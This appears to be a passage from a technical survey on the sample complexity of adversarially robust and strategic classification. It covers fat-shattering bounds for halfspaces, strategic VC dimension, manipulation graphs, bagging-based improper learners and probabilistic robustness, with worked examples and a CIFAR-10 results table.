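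It is small because the strict version requires a margin. A halfspace with a weight vector w of length 1 labels the whole ball around x_i correctly when y_i(w·x_i − b) > 0.1, so every input must be more than 0.1 from the boundary, on the side its label requires. The fat-shattering dimension measures this for functions with numerical outputs. A class fat-shatters m points at scale γ if there are levels s₁, …, s_m such that, for every choice of labels, some function f in the class satisfies

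y_i(f(x_i) − s_i) ≥ γ for every i.

The dimension is the largest such m. Montasser and colleagues point out that the strict version equals the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ for linear classifiers and Euclidean balls of radius γ.

To check the constant, first consider boundaries through the origin, so that b = 0. Adding the m margin conditions gives w·(y₁x₁ + … + y_m x_m) > 0.1m, so the length of the sum in brackets must exceed 0.1m for every choice of labels. If we choose the labels by fair coin tosses, the average squared length of the sum is ‖x₁‖² + … + ‖x_m‖², which is at most m, so some choice of labels gives a length of at most √m. Therefore 0.1m < √m, which means m < 100. We can reach m = 99 with perpendicular unit vectors, because w = (y₁x₁ + … + y₉₉x₉₉)/√99 puts every input at distance 1/√99 ≈ 0.1005 from the boundary. If points on the boundary counted as correct, as the "≥"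 in the definition of fat-shattering allows, the maximum would be 100.

Allowing a free b makes little difference, because b cancels when we add the margin conditions for labellings with equally many positive and negative inputs. Over these labellings, the average squared length is at most m²/(m − 1), which rules out m ≥ 102. The 101 corners of a regular simplex on the unit sphere show that m = 101 is possible. Their hardest labellings split them 50 to 51 and have a best margin of about 0.100005, just above what is needed. In general, the strict version is about (R/r)² for data in a ball of radius R and an attack of radius r, as long as this is below the number of dimensions.

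About 100/ε examples may still not be enough, because the robust shattering dimension in the same ball is at least 1,000. To see this, let v be a unit vector. The points perpendicular to v form a 999-dimensional space, so ordinary halfspaces can shatter 1,000 of them, z₁, …, z₁₀₀₀, all within 0.99 of the origin. The attacker can move both x_i⁺ = z_i + 0.1v and x_i⁻ = z_i − 0.1v to z_i.

For any labels y₁, …, y₁₀₀₀, choose a unit vector u perpendicular to v and a number c so that y_i(u·z_i − c) is positive for every i. Then tilt the boundary by a small angle θ, using w = cos θ v + sin θ u and b = c sin θ. The signed distance of the i-th example from this boundary is

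0.1 cos θ + sin θ · y_i(u·z_i − c).

For small θ, the first term is about 0.1 − 0.05θ², and the second is about θ times a positive number. Their sum therefore exceeds 0.1 for every i once θ is small enough, so the halfspace labels every perturbation set correctly.

Since AVC(H, U) is an upper bound on the robust shattering dimension, that dimension is 1,000 or 1,001. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this gives an explicit lower bound of about 624 examples. Using the strict version of the dimension instead lowers the bound to about 62. The realizable formula for RERM gives an upper bound of about 1.3 million, so the constants leave a wide gap between the lower and upper bounds.

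Ordinary learning is much easier on these data. The halfspace with w = v and b = 0 labels every unaltered example correctly, and the learner can find it without knowing the labels of the individual points z_i. But the attacker can move every example onto this halfspace's boundary. A robust classifier has to tilt the boundary so that each z_i is on the correct side, and the direction of the tilt depends on all 1,000 labels.

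Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, prove that this gap exists for attacks in every ℓ_p norm with p > 1. They consider data that some halfspace classifies with no robust errors and whose diameter is at most a fixed multiple of the margin. For every learner and sample size n, some such distribution gives the learner an expected robust risk of at least order d/n, while the halfspace with the largest margin on the sample has an ordinary error of order 1/n, whatever the dimension. The theorem requires the multiple to be above 20, so it doesn't cover the ball example, where the multiple is exactly 2/0.1 = 20, but the construction with v does.

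More separation between the two labels removes the dependence on d. If some halfspace makes no robust errors at radius r + γ and the attacker can move inputs by at most r, Bhattacharjee and colleagues give an algorithm whose expected robust risk is of order (Δ/γ)²/n, where Δ is the diameter of the data. For data of diameter 2 that are separable at radius 0.2, an attack of radius 0.1 gives a risk of order 400/n in any number of dimensions.

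Fat-shattering explains why the lower-bound construction no longer works. Each example is now more than r + γ from the boundary and within r of its shared point, so the shared point is more than γ from the boundary on the correct side. The halfspaces therefore fat-shatter the shared points at scale γ. In the ball example, the shared points lie within 1.1 of the origin, so at most 121 of them can be fat-shattered at γ = 0.1. This limit grows like 1/γ² as γ shrinks, until only the number of dimensions restricts the construction.

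## Test points with preferences of their own

The robust loss treats every test point as if it wanted the wrong label. Spammers do want the wrong label, but senders of legitimate messages want the right one. Loan applicants all want approval, whether or not they would repay, and any of them may open or close accounts to improve a credit score. Strategic classification is the study of test points that alter their features, at a cost, to get the label they prefer, whether or not it is correct.

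This difference can change the best achievable risk. Suppose again that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a message is spam exactly when it scores at least 0.5, and a score can move by up to 0.1 in either direction. Against an attacker, the lowest robust risk is 0.2. If all senders instead want to get through, a filter with its cut-off at 0.4 makes no errors, because the messages that can get below 0.4 are exactly those that started below 0.5. But legitimate senders with scores between 0.4 and 0.5 have to edit their messages.

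### The strategic VC dimension

Sundaram and colleagues describe a test point by its input x, its true label y and a preference r. The number r is positive if the point prefers the label +1 and negative if it prefers −1. Their example is COVID-19 testing early in the pandemic, when some people wanted a test and others avoided one for fear of losing income. Changing x to z costs c(z; x), and staying put is free. Once the learner has published a classifier h, the point chooses the z that maximises

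r · 1[h(z) = +1] − c(z; x).

A test point x with preference r moves only if h gives x the unwanted label and moving to some z with the wanted label costs at most |r|. (We assume that it moves if the cost is exactly |r|.) Its true label stays the same. The outcome is the label that h gives the point after any move. For a set R of possible preferences, the strategic VC dimension, SVC(H, R, c), is the largest number of pairs (x, r), with r in R, on which the classifiers in H produce every pattern of outcomes.

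The outcome depends on x and r but not on y, so we can treat r as an extra feature and apply the ordinary theory. In the agnostic case, choosing the classifier with the fewest wrong outcomes on the training sample requires on the order of (SVC + log(1/δ))/ε² examples. The training data must contain the unaltered inputs and each point's preference.

The adversarial VC dimension is a special case of the strategic VC dimension (SVC). Let R contain only ρ and −ρ, and let U(x) contain the inputs z with c(z; x) ≤ ρ. A point that prefers +1 receives that label exactly when h labels some z in U(x) as +1, or equivalently, when h makes a robust error on (x, −1). Likewise, a point that prefers −1 corresponds to the example (x, +1). Outcome patterns therefore match robust error patterns one to one, and SVC(H, {ρ, −ρ}, c) = AVC(H, U).

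### Equal dimensions, different difficulty

A large dimension has worse consequences in the strategic problem than in the adversarial one. Against an attacker, a point's label determines its preference, so a shattered set comes with one fixed labelling. When labels and preferences can vary independently, for each labelling of the shattered set some classifier in H gets every outcome right. The labels a learner has seen then give it no information about the others, so the lower bound from ordinary learning applies to every learner, proper or improper.

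On a d-dimensional grid, the point function h_a labels only a as +1. If every point prefers the label +1 and can move by up to one step in each coordinate, the outcome for x under h_a is +1 exactly when x is within one step of a in every coordinate. The class has ordinary VC dimension 1, but with these outcomes it shatters d points, so every learner needs on the order of d/ε examples in the realizable case. Against an attacker, a learner needs no data for this class, so treating these points as attackers would badly understate the data needed.

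The adversarial VC dimension can also be larger than the strategic dimension. This happens with rules that each reject a single grid point and accept all others. If every applicant wants acceptance and can move one step, every rule accepts everyone, so the strategic dimension is 0. These rules are the negations of the point functions, so their adversarial VC dimension is still between d and 2d.

### Preferences of different strengths

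For halfspaces, the dimension stays at d + 1 − dim V for any bounded set of preferences, as long as all points share one seminorm cost. V now contains the directions in which movement is free. If we scale w to have dual norm 1, the outcome is +1 exactly when

w·x − b ≥ −r.

Each point's preference shifts its threshold by a fixed amount, regardless of how the boundary is tilted. If all points have the same preference, the learner can cancel the shift by changing b, as the spam filter does by lowering its cut-off. The lowest error rate is then the same as without manipulation.

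Unequal preferences leave the sample size unchanged but can make the computation harder. Sundaram and colleagues show how to find a halfspace that gets every training outcome right, when one exists, in polynomial time if every negative example's preference for the label +1 is at least as strong as every positive example's. For arbitrary preferences, they prove that this task is NP-hard by reduction from the problem of splitting a list of integers into two parts with equal sums. The difficulty comes from requiring w to have dual norm exactly 1, which is not a convex condition. Relaxing it to "at most 1" gives a convex problem, but rescaling the solution to the required norm is guaranteed to work only under that condition on preferences.

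For other classes, varying strengths can raise the dimension itself. Sundaram and colleagues construct a class with n applicants and one profile for each subset of them. Each classifier accepts a single profile. The cost to applicant i of adopting a profile is i if the profile's subset includes that applicant, and i + 1 otherwise. The table shows the case n = 2, where applicant 1 will accept a cost of up to 1 and applicant 2 a cost of up to 2.

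| Subset for the accepted profile | Cost to applicant 1 | Cost to applicant 2 | Accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 3 | neither |
| {1} | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| {2} | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 2 | both |

With n applicants, if applicant i will pay up to i, the classifiers produce every pattern of acceptances, so the strategic dimension is n. If everyone will pay the same amount, at most one applicant's outcome depends on the classifier, because the others can afford either every profile or none. The ordinary VC dimension is 1, and so is the adversarial VC dimension (AVC) at any uniform strength from 1 to n. Calculating AVC for a typical or maximum budget would therefore give 1, even though the strategic dimension is n when budgets differ.

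A safer calculation includes the budget in the input, so two people with the same features but different budgets have different perturbation sets. Upper bounds that allow arbitrary perturbation sets, such as the counting bound, still apply. Quantifier elimination is another option for classes and costs defined by polynomial inequalities, as in *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*.

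### Separable costs

A cost is separable if it has the form

c(z; x) = max{c₂(z) − c₁(x), 0}

for some functions c₁ and c₂. We can think of c₂(z) as the price of presenting as z and of c₁(x) as the credit that x provides towards it. The bound of 2 that Sundaram and colleagues prove for such costs requires that no preference is zero. Points with r = 0 have nothing to gain from moving, so allowing them would bring back the ordinary VC dimension.

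The bound can be lowered to 1. A point x can reach every z with c₂(z) ≤ c₁(x) + |r|, so the sets that different points can reach are nested. The published proof shows that two of any three points prefer the same label and that no class shatters those two, which leaves open only pairs with opposite preferences. The argument for nested perturbation sets rules out those pairs too, because no classifier can give both points the label they do not prefer. The paper's remark that linear classifiers attain the value 2 is therefore mistaken.

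Separable costs are a strong assumption because, as Sundaram and colleagues point out, they make at least one of the two moves between any pair of inputs free. Suppose one student has 80 in mathematics and 95 in literature, and another has the marks reversed. At least one of them could present as the other at no cost, whereas in reality both changes would take effort.

Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian (2024), in *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification*, let each of G groups have its own separable cost, since one group may, for example, find it easier to pay for test tutoring. Members of the same group still have nested options, so a shattered set contains at most one person from each group and the dimension is at most G. If the groups' costs differ only by a constant factor, everyone's options are nested and the dimension is still at most 1. Diana and colleagues want to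 minimise the highest error rate of any group. Under a further condition on how the groups' costs relate to each other, they come within γ of the optimum over all possible classifiers if the smallest group has on the order of (G log n + log(G/δ))/γ² of the n training examples.

### Manipulation graphs

Sometimes it is easier to list the possible changes than to put a price on them. A manipulation graph has an arrow from x to z if a person with features x can present as z. Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, study graphs with at most k arrows out of each input, where everyone wants the label +1. For a class of VC dimension d, they bound the strategic dimension by order d log(kd). The counting bound removes the extra log d, because each person has at most k + 1 options, including staying put:

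SVC ≤ 2d log₂(e(k + 1)).

For d = 10 and k = 20, solving the counting inequality numerically gives an upper bound of 90. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the realizable formula then gives a sample size of about 116,000, compared with 12,800 when test points cannot change.

Cohen and colleagues show that the factor log k is sometimes necessary, using a class much like the one with private errors. For d = 1 and k = 16, four applicants have 16 options each, and 16 classifiers produce all 16 patterns of acceptance, although no two classifiers accept the same option. Ten independent copies of this class together have VC dimension 10 and strategic dimension 40.

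Learners that take votes can avoid the factor log k against an attacker, but not when test points have preferences of their own, because the applicants' true labels can follow any of the patterns. Cohen and colleagues state a lower bound of order (d log k + log(1/δ))/ε for every learner in the realizable case. If k is unlimited, even a class of VC dimension 1 can be impossible to learn.

In practice, a lender may see only features that applicants have already altered. Cohen and colleagues suggest accepting everyone while collecting data, so that applicants have no reason to change anything. A lender might find this expensive. They also consider a learner that knows only that the graph belongs to a finite family 𝒢. If applicants choose at random among the changes that would get them accepted, the learner can infer enough about the graph from the changes they make. In the realizable case, this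 adds on the order of k log|𝒢|/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors.

### Counting forced changes as errors

The spam filter with its cut-off at 0.4 makes no errors only because some legitimate senders edit their messages. Lechner and Urner (2022), in *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification*, propose a loss that also counts these forced changes. If everyone prefers the label +1, the loss of h on (x, y) is 1 in either of two cases:

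- h(x) ≠ y;
- h(x) = −1, but x can change to some z with h(z) = +1.

In the spam example, where the preferred label is "legitimate", every cut-off from 0.4 to 0.5 has a risk of 0.1 under this loss, halfway between the strategic risk of 0 and the robust risk of 0.2. If scores are unevenly spread, the choice between 0.4 and 0.5 depends on whether legitimate messages that would need editing are more common than spam that could get past the filter.

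This loss is a one-sided version of the robust loss, in which the attacker can alter negative examples but not positive ones. Lechner and Urner adapt the results of Montasser and colleagues to it. Improper learners can learn every class of finite VC dimension, whatever the manipulation graph, but for some class of VC dimension 1 and some graph, every proper learner fails even in the realizable case. Counting forced changes makes learning possible in cases where the strategic dimension is infinite, because a positive example that has to move to be classified as positive now counts as an error. H then contains no perfect classifier for many of the labellings that made the problem unlearnable.

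Lechner and Urner give a sufficient condition for proper learning. For each h in H, take the set of inputs that h rejects but that can change into inputs h accepts. If the collection of these sets has finite VC dimension b and H has finite VC dimension d, a proper learner succeeds by minimising the loss on the training sample. The counting argument used for boundary regions bounds the dimension of the loss class by 4.7(d + b), which improves on their bound of order (d + b) log(d + b).

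One of their examples covers changes that only go upwards in a partial order, such as adding qualifications to an application. Suppose anyone can make any upward change, and a classifier that accepts one application also accepts every application above it. If x lies below x′ and x′ can gain acceptance by changing, then so can x. A shattered set therefore contains no two comparable inputs, so b is at most the size of the largest set of pairwise incomparable inputs.

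## What to do when the dimension is infinite

When the adversarial VC dimension is infinite, RERM has no guarantee, and for some classes no other way of choosing a classifier from H works either. A learner that votes over several members of H still succeeds whenever VC(H) is finite. Below, d is VC(H) and m is the number of training examples.

### Why every proper learner can fail

Montasser and colleagues prove this using the classifiers with private errors, each of which mislabels altered inputs that no other classifier mislabels. For a learner that gets m examples, they take 3m inputs with disjoint perturbation sets, label them all +1, and keep only the classifiers that err under attack on exactly m of them. The data distribution is uniform on 2m of the inputs, and the learner is not told which 2m. One classifier errs under attack only on the other m inputs, so the problem is realizable.

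A proper learner must output a classifier with m robust errors, and its best choice is one that errs only on inputs it has not seen. Suppose the distribution's 2m inputs are picked at random. The sample contains at most m of them, so any input outside the sample is one of the 2m with probability at least 1/2. On average, at least m/2 of the classifier's errors therefore fall on these 2m inputs, and its expected robust risk is at least (m/2)/(2m) = 1/4. Since the risk never exceeds 1, it is above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. For at least one choice of the 2m inputs, the risk must be above 1/8 with at least this probability.

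With m = 1, there are three inputs and three classifiers, each of which errs on one input. The learner sees one input and must pick a classifier that errs on one of the other two. Half the time, that classifier errs on the input that occurs in the data, and its robust risk is then 1/2.

A larger sample would solve the problem for this class. To make proper learning fail at every sample size m, Montasser and colleagues place one such class for each m in a separate region of space. The classifiers of one region label the unaltered inputs of all other regions −1, so they are useless there. The combined class still has VC dimension 1, but no proper learner can robustly learn it from any number of examples. This rules out RERM and any method that minimises a smooth substitute for the robust loss over H.

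A vote gets around this, because the majority of any three classifiers from one region labels every altered input there +1.

### The first improper learner

The general method that Montasser and colleagues gave in 2019 also outputs a majority vote. It runs RERM on every subset of the training data of a fixed size of order d. It then combines some of the resulting classifiers by boosting, which repeatedly gives more weight to altered inputs that earlier classifiers got wrong. The final vote makes no robust errors on the training sample.

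The bound uses the dual VC dimension d\*, which comes from exchanging the roles of inputs and classifiers. Each input z assigns the label h(z) to every classifier h, and d\* is the size of the largest set of classifiers on which the inputs produce every labelling. A vote of O(d\*) classifiers is enough. Each is built from O(d) training examples, so k = O(d·d\*) training examples determine the whole vote.

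A classifier that depends on so few examples cannot easily overfit. Once we fix which k examples determine it, the other m − k act as fresh test data, and a classifier with robust risk above ε passes all of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^(m−k). There are at most m^k ways to choose the k examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robust risk is therefore at most

(k ln m + ln(1/δ))/(m − k).

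The adversarial VC dimension does not appear in this argument. In the realizable case, the resulting sample size is of order

(d·d\*/ε) log(d·d\*/ε) + log(1/δ)/ε.

Since d\* can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, the bound can be exponential in d. For d = 10, d\* can be 2,047, which makes the bound about 2,000 times the ordinary requirement, ignoring constants and logarithms. Montasser and colleagues asked whether the growth could be linear in d. They also suggested trying bagging, which trains the same learner on many random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote of the resulting predictors.

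### Two bagging results in 2026

Montasser answered the question seven years later, in August 2026, using bagging. He proved that a vote over RERM classifiers, each trained on a bootstrap sample, needs only order (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples in the realizable case, for every perturbation map. For each bootstrap sample, the learner picks a random length t between m/4 and m − 1, then draws t examples with replacement from the first t training examples.

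Hanneke and Shaeiri found the same rate independently and published it in September. They also obtained a rate of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic case, where Montasser's bound has an extra factor of about log² m. Both of their rates match those of ordinary learning up to constants. Like RERM, these learners need to know only the perturbation sets of the training inputs.

Hanneke and Shaeiri form their samples by tossing a fair coin for each training example to decide whether to keep it. In its exact form, the learner does this for all 2^m subsets of the data:

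1. For each subset A of the training examples, run RERM on A and call the result h_A.
2. Label any new input z with the majority label among the 2^m values h_A(z).

### Leaving out one example at a time

To estimate the robust risk of this vote, leave out training example i, build the vote from the remaining examples, and let the attacker alter example i. Let q be the number of examples i for which the vote misclassifies the altered example. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that q ≤ 60d for realizable data, however many examples there are.

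The argument is shorter for the classifiers with private errors. Suppose the vote without example i mislabels some altered input z_i. Only one classifier g mislabels z_i, so at least half of the runs without example i returned g. These are at least a quarter of all 2^m runs, so at most four different classifiers can be the g for some i. RERM never returns g from a subset that contains an example on which g errs. If g errs on r training examples, only a share 2^(−r) of the subsets can return it, so r is at most 2. Four classifiers with at most two errors each give q ≤ 8, however large the adversarial VC dimension is.

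In general, many classifiers may mislabel the same altered input, and Sauer's lemma limits how many different error patterns they produce. For each of the q failures, the proof fixes one altered input z_i in U(x_i) that the vote without example i mislabels. It then counts subsets in two ways.

- **Many subsets produce many errors.** At least half of the runs without example i mislabel z_i, which is at least a quarter of all runs. An average run therefore mislabels at least q/4 of the points z_i. If fewer than 1/16 of the runs mislabelled q/5 or more of them, the average would be below q/16 + (15/16)(q/5) = q/4. So at least 2^m/16 subsets produce q/5 or more errors.
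- **No single pattern of errors can come from many subsets.** If h_A mislabels z_i, then A does not contain example i, because RERM makes no robust errors on the examples it has seen. All the subsets that produce one particular pattern with at least q/5 errors must omit the same q/5 or more examples. There are at most 2^(m−q/5) such subsets.

By Sauer's lemma, H produces at most (eq/d)^d patterns on the q points when q ≥ d. Some pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least 2^m/(16(eq/d)^d) subsets. Comparing this with the upper limit gives

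2^(q/5) ≤ 16 (eq/d)^d.

The left side grows faster, and the inequality fails once q reaches 60d. For d = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610. Using the exact sum in Sauer's lemma lowers the limit for d = 1 from 60 errors to 48.

The proof avoids the adversarial VC dimension by fixing the points z_i before counting patterns, so VC(H) limits the number of patterns. For a single RERM classifier, the worst alterations depend on h, and the number of patterns can be as large as 2^q.

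### From leave-one-out errors to robust risk

If we draw m + 1 examples from the same source and leave one out, that one serves as a fresh test example. The vote trained on the other m examples therefore has an expected robust risk of at most 60d/(m + 1). With d = 1 and 6,000 training examples, this bound is below 1 per cent, whatever the adversarial VC dimension. For point functions on a 100-dimensional grid, where d is also 1 but the adversarial VC dimension is at least 100, the realizable formula for RERM gives a sample size of at least 827,000 for ε = 0.01.

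This bound holds on average over training samples. To get a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, the learner builds one vote from the first t examples for each t from about m/4 to m − 1, then takes the majority of these votes. If the attacker fools the final majority, the same altered input fools at least half of these votes. The final robust risk is therefore at most twice the average robust risk of the votes, which is of order (d + log(1/δ))/m with high probability.

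When no classifier in H fits the data, RERM can err on examples it has seen, and a simple majority vote is too crude. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead score z by the share of runs that label it +1. They average these scores over a range of sample lengths and use a held-out third of the data to choose the cut-off above which the learner outputs +1.

Their proof for this case again fixes one altered input per example. Give example i the sign +1 if the random subset omits it and −1 if the subset includes it. These signs are fair coin tosses, so the Rademacher complexity of H at the fixed points limits how far the errors on omitted examples can exceed those on included ones. RERM keeps the errors on included examples low. If R\* is the lowest robust risk in H, the learner's robust risk exceeds it by at most a constant times

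√(R\*(d + log(1/δ))/m) + (d + log(1/δ))/m.

The first term produces the 1/ε² rate. If R\* is at most about ε, on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough, as in the realizable case.

### When one classifier can replace the vote

Hanneke and Shaeiri use the projection number of H to show that, for some classes, a proper learner can do nearly as well as the vote under every attack. The projection number is the smallest integer k ≥ 2 such that, for any finite list of classifiers from H, some classifier in H agrees with the list's majority at every point where fewer than 1/k of the list disagree with that majority.

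For thresholds on a line, k = 2, because a majority vote of thresholds is itself a threshold, with its cut-off at the median. For intervals, including the empty one, k = 3. If two points each lie in more than two thirds of the intervals on a list, then more than a third of the intervals contain both points, and therefore every point between them. So one interval can cover every point that lies in more than two thirds of the intervals and avoid every point that lies in fewer than a third.

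The proper learner replaces the vote with such a member of H. It can then err at z_i only if at least a share 1/k of the runs without example i do. The same counting argument leads to a sample size of order

(k d log k + log(1/δ))/ε

in the realizable case. For intervals, k and d are constants, so order (1 + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough. Yet the adversarial VC dimension of intervals can be infinite, by the same construction as for boxes in the plane, with finite sets of points on a line in place of the polygons. RERM may then return a poor interval even though the class contains a good one that another proper learner can find.

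The class that no proper learner can robustly learn has an infinite projection number. For any given altered input, nearly all the classifiers in a long list from one region output +1, but no single member of H outputs +1 on every altered input.

### How many runs of RERM the vote takes

The exact vote is impossible to compute for realistic samples, since 6,000 examples would require 2^6000 runs of RERM. A random selection of runs can replace the full set if each label's share of the votes is close to its exact share at every input simultaneously. This requirement is uniform convergence with the roles of inputs and classifiers exchanged, so the number of runs needed depends on d\*.

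Montasser's algorithm needs order d\* + log(1/δ) runs in total. Hanneke and Shaeiri's sampled version needs order d\* + log(m/δ) runs for each sample length t. The runs are independent, so a learner can do them in parallel. The 2019 method needed order m^d runs, followed by sequential boosting rounds.

For halfspaces, d\* is of the same order as d, and for networks of threshold units it is at most polynomial in d. In the worst case it is 2^(d+1) − 1, and Montasser proves that a learner sometimes needs at least that many calls to RERM. For every d and every sample size, there is a family of classes with VC dimension d and this largest possible d\*. Any learner that makes fewer than d\* calls to RERM has robust risk above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3 on some class in the family. By contrast, when there is no attacker, a majority vote of three ERM classifiers is an optimal learner.

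For d = 1, d\* is 3, so two runs can be too few. Suppose RERM returns f₁ and f₂. In Montasser's construction, there are then two inputs u and v with these labels:

| Input | f₁ | f₂ | Every other classifier in H |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| v | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The classifier with zero robust risk is very probably one of the others, because H is large and the data do not rule out many of its classifiers. The attacker can usually move positive test examples to u and negative ones to v, so the learner needs to label u positive and v negative. But f₁ and f₂ each give u and v the same label, so the learner cannot use them to tell u from v. The input space contains many separate blocks, each with its own copy of u and v in random positions, and most blocks never appear in the training data. On those blocks the learner can only guess, and it errs about half the time. For larger d,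 a similar pair of inputs exists for any 2^(d+1) − 2 returned classifiers.

The lower bound applies to learners that access H only through RERM. A learner that can use the structure of H directly may need fewer runs. The upper bounds also assume that each run minimises the robust loss exactly, which adversarial training of a neural network only approximates. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether voting over adversarially trained networks improves their robustness on new data.

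### Settling for most perturbations

Another response is to change the loss. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) require a classifier to be right on most perturbations of an input instead of all of them. They fix a probability distribution over the perturbations and a tolerance ρ between 0 and 1. The loss on (x, y) is 1 if the classifier mislabels a random perturbation of x with probability greater than ρ, and 0 otherwise.

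In the example from *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, this change lowers the dimension of the loss class from m to 1. Robey and colleagues state that for each ρ₀ below 1/2, there is a class that needs a sample size of order log(1/ρ₀) for the worst-case loss, but only a constant sample size for any tolerance between ρ₀ and 1 − ρ₀. The class depends on ρ₀, and the distribution over perturbations must have a density and cover the whole perturbation set. Lowering the dimension from 10 to 1 requires a ρ₀ of about 0.001.

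The reduction does not happen for every class. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* proves that, whenever 0 ≤ ρ < 1, some class of VC dimension at most 1 cannot be learned by any proper learner under the relaxed loss. The proof uses an ordinary attack, with perturbations spread uniformly over a ball. For ρ = 0.01, all the classifiers mislabel the same 1 per cent of each ball, which uses up the tolerance. Each classifier also mislabels tiny regions of its own, and one of these is enough to push it over the limit. The earlier argument with 3m inputs then applies.

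Proper learning becomes possible again if the learner competes with a stricter standard than the one used to judge it. The same paper shows that plain RERM, trained against the worst case, returns a classifier whose relaxed risk is at most ε above the lowest worst-case robust risk in H. A sufficient sample size is of order

((d/ρ²) log(1/(ρε)) + log(1/δ))/ε²,

even if the adversarial VC dimension is infinite. RERM does not need to know the distribution over perturbations.

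The proof uses a third loss that is at least the relaxed loss and at most the worst-case loss. If a share p of the perturbations of x gets the wrong label, this loss is the smaller of p/ρ and 1. Since p is an average over perturbations chosen independently of the classifier, the Rademacher complexity of these averages is at most that of H on fixed altered inputs, which VC(H) bounds. Dividing by ρ multiplies the complexity by at most 1/ρ. The training and true values of the third loss are therefore close for every h in H, so RERM's performance on the sample carries over to new examples.

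The paper gives a similar guarantee for a learner that minimises the relaxed loss at a smaller tolerance ρ′ and is evaluated at ρ, with ρ − ρ′ replacing ρ in the sample size. In both cases, a small tolerance requires a large sample. For ρ = 0.01, the factor 1/ρ² multiplies d by 10,000.

A network can be robust to 99 per cent of perturbations and still have almost no robustness to an attacker. Robey and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and allowed perturbations to change each colour value by up to 8/255. Their own method minimises the average loss over the worst share ρ of random perturbations. The table gives the percentages of test images each network labelled correctly.

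| Training method | Unaltered | On at least 99% of random perturbations | Under a gradient-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 | 79.2 | 1.3 |
| Adversarial | 84.4 | 82.3 | 47.1 |
| Robey and colleagues | 93.8 | 88.6 | 0.7 |

The method is nearly as accurate as ordinary training and does best on random perturbations, but the attack defeats it on more than 99 per cent of images.

Halfspaces show why the two kinds of robustness differ in high dimensions. An attacker who can move an input a Euclidean distance r can bring it r closer to the boundary. A random perturbation from the same ball brings it far less close, because most of the movement is parallel to the boundary. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and in that many dimensions an input about 0.042r from the boundary can withstand 99 per cent of the random perturbations. For two Gaussian classes, Robey and colleagues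 prove that the extra error from requiring robustness to most perturbations shrinks like one over the square root of the number of dimensions for any fixed tolerance above zero, but does not shrink when the tolerance is zero. The relaxed loss therefore suits random disturbances such as sensor noise, because no attacker is searching for the remaining 1 per cent.
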